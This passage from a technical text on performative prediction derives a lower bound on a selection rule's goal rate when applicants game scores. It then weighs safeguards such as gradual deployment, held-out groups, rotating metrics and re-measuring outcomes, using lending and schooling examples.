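With a = 0.8, k = 2 and δ = 0.1, the floor is 0.6/1.2 = 0.50. If the change is that a tenth of all applicants game the score, the actual rate is 0.4/0.6 = 0.67.

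One more step gives a better floor. Let t = a − kδ and consider the quantity w(V − t), which always lies between −kt and k(1 − t), a range of width k. Its average over P₀ is a − t = kδ, so its average over D can't be below zero. That means E_D[wV] ≥ t · E_D[w], and therefore

goal rate ≥ a − kδ

The floor in the example rises to 0.60. It can't be higher, because the rate is exactly 0.60 if a tenth of applicants, all of whom had good scores and would have repaid, now default.

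Stronger selection amplifies the harm from feedback, since a change of δ in the population can reduce performance among the selected cases by up to kδ. A lender with k = 2 and a = 0.8 is sure to beat the reference rate of 0.5 as long as δ is below 0.15. With k = 10, δ must be below 0.05 even if the lender's predictions on old data are perfect. If a lender accepts only the best 1% of applicants and another 1% get in by forgery, half of the accepted group are forgers.

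Unlike a density-ratio bound, this one covers kinds of cases that never occurred in P₀, provided the rule gives them a weight of at most k. But total variation counts a tiny change as fully as a large one, so δ can be 1, making the bound useless, even when the change is small as measured by ε-sensitivity.

The bound also needs a reliable value of δ. Performative power, P, can be used for this if dist is 1 for any change in a person's data and 0 for no change, and z(u) is the data from before deployment, because δ is then at most P for every rule in F. But experiments usually give lower bounds on P, and using one in the formula would make the floor too high.

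### Safeguards and their limits

Apart from scoring people on features that cause the goal, an institution has several ways to limit feedback or notice it early.

**Gradual deployment.** The effects of small changes to a rule are easier to predict. In the linear model that Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use, ignoring feedback adds α²d² to the squared error, where α is the strength of the feedback and d² is the average squared difference between old and new predictions. Halving the change in predictions therefore quarters the extra error.

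Data from one deployment can also rule out some alternatives without a trial. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a search method that scores every candidate rule on the population already observed, then accounts for how much deploying each candidate could change that population. Suppose the current rule has a loss of 0.20 and a candidate has a loss of 0.30 on the same data. If deploying the candidate could lower its loss by at most 0.05, its loss would still be at least 0.25, so there is no need to try it.

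Small steps don't help if the population changes abruptly at a threshold, or if people take longer to respond than the institution waits between steps, as in the example where gaming spread over several rounds.

**Held-out groups.** An institution can keep a random group under the old rule and compare it with everybody else. This separates the effect of the rule from outside changes such as a recession. But if members of the held-out group have heard about the new score and started gaming it anyway, the group can't show what the population would have been like without the rule. Holding out a group also raises an ethical problem, because it may deny that group a better rule or keep everybody else under a worse one.

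**Secret or rotating metrics.** Secrecy makes gaming harder, but people can often infer a rule from its decisions. Rotation may not help either. Suppose a lender tosses a coin to decide whether to score applicants on savings or on text messages, and applicants must choose their effort before the toss. In the effort model, they respond to the average weights, (0.5, 0.5), exactly as they did when the lender published the mixed rule. Rotation works better when each metric takes a lot of upfront effort to game, since applicants then have to repeat that effort for each metric, but the lender needs several metrics that are all worth using.

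**Measuring the goal again.** The most direct check is to measure V in the new population, including people whom the rule rejects. A lender could make loans to 1,000 randomly chosen rejected applicants and estimate the repayment rate among all rejected applicants with a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The lender would lose money on any defaults and would have to wait for the results until the loans fell due. Some goals take much longer to observe, such as the earnings at age 25 that researchers measured for the Texas pupils. The rule also must not use the new measurement. If schools' ratings depended on their former pupils' earnings, schools would have a reason to turn away children who seemed likely to earn little.
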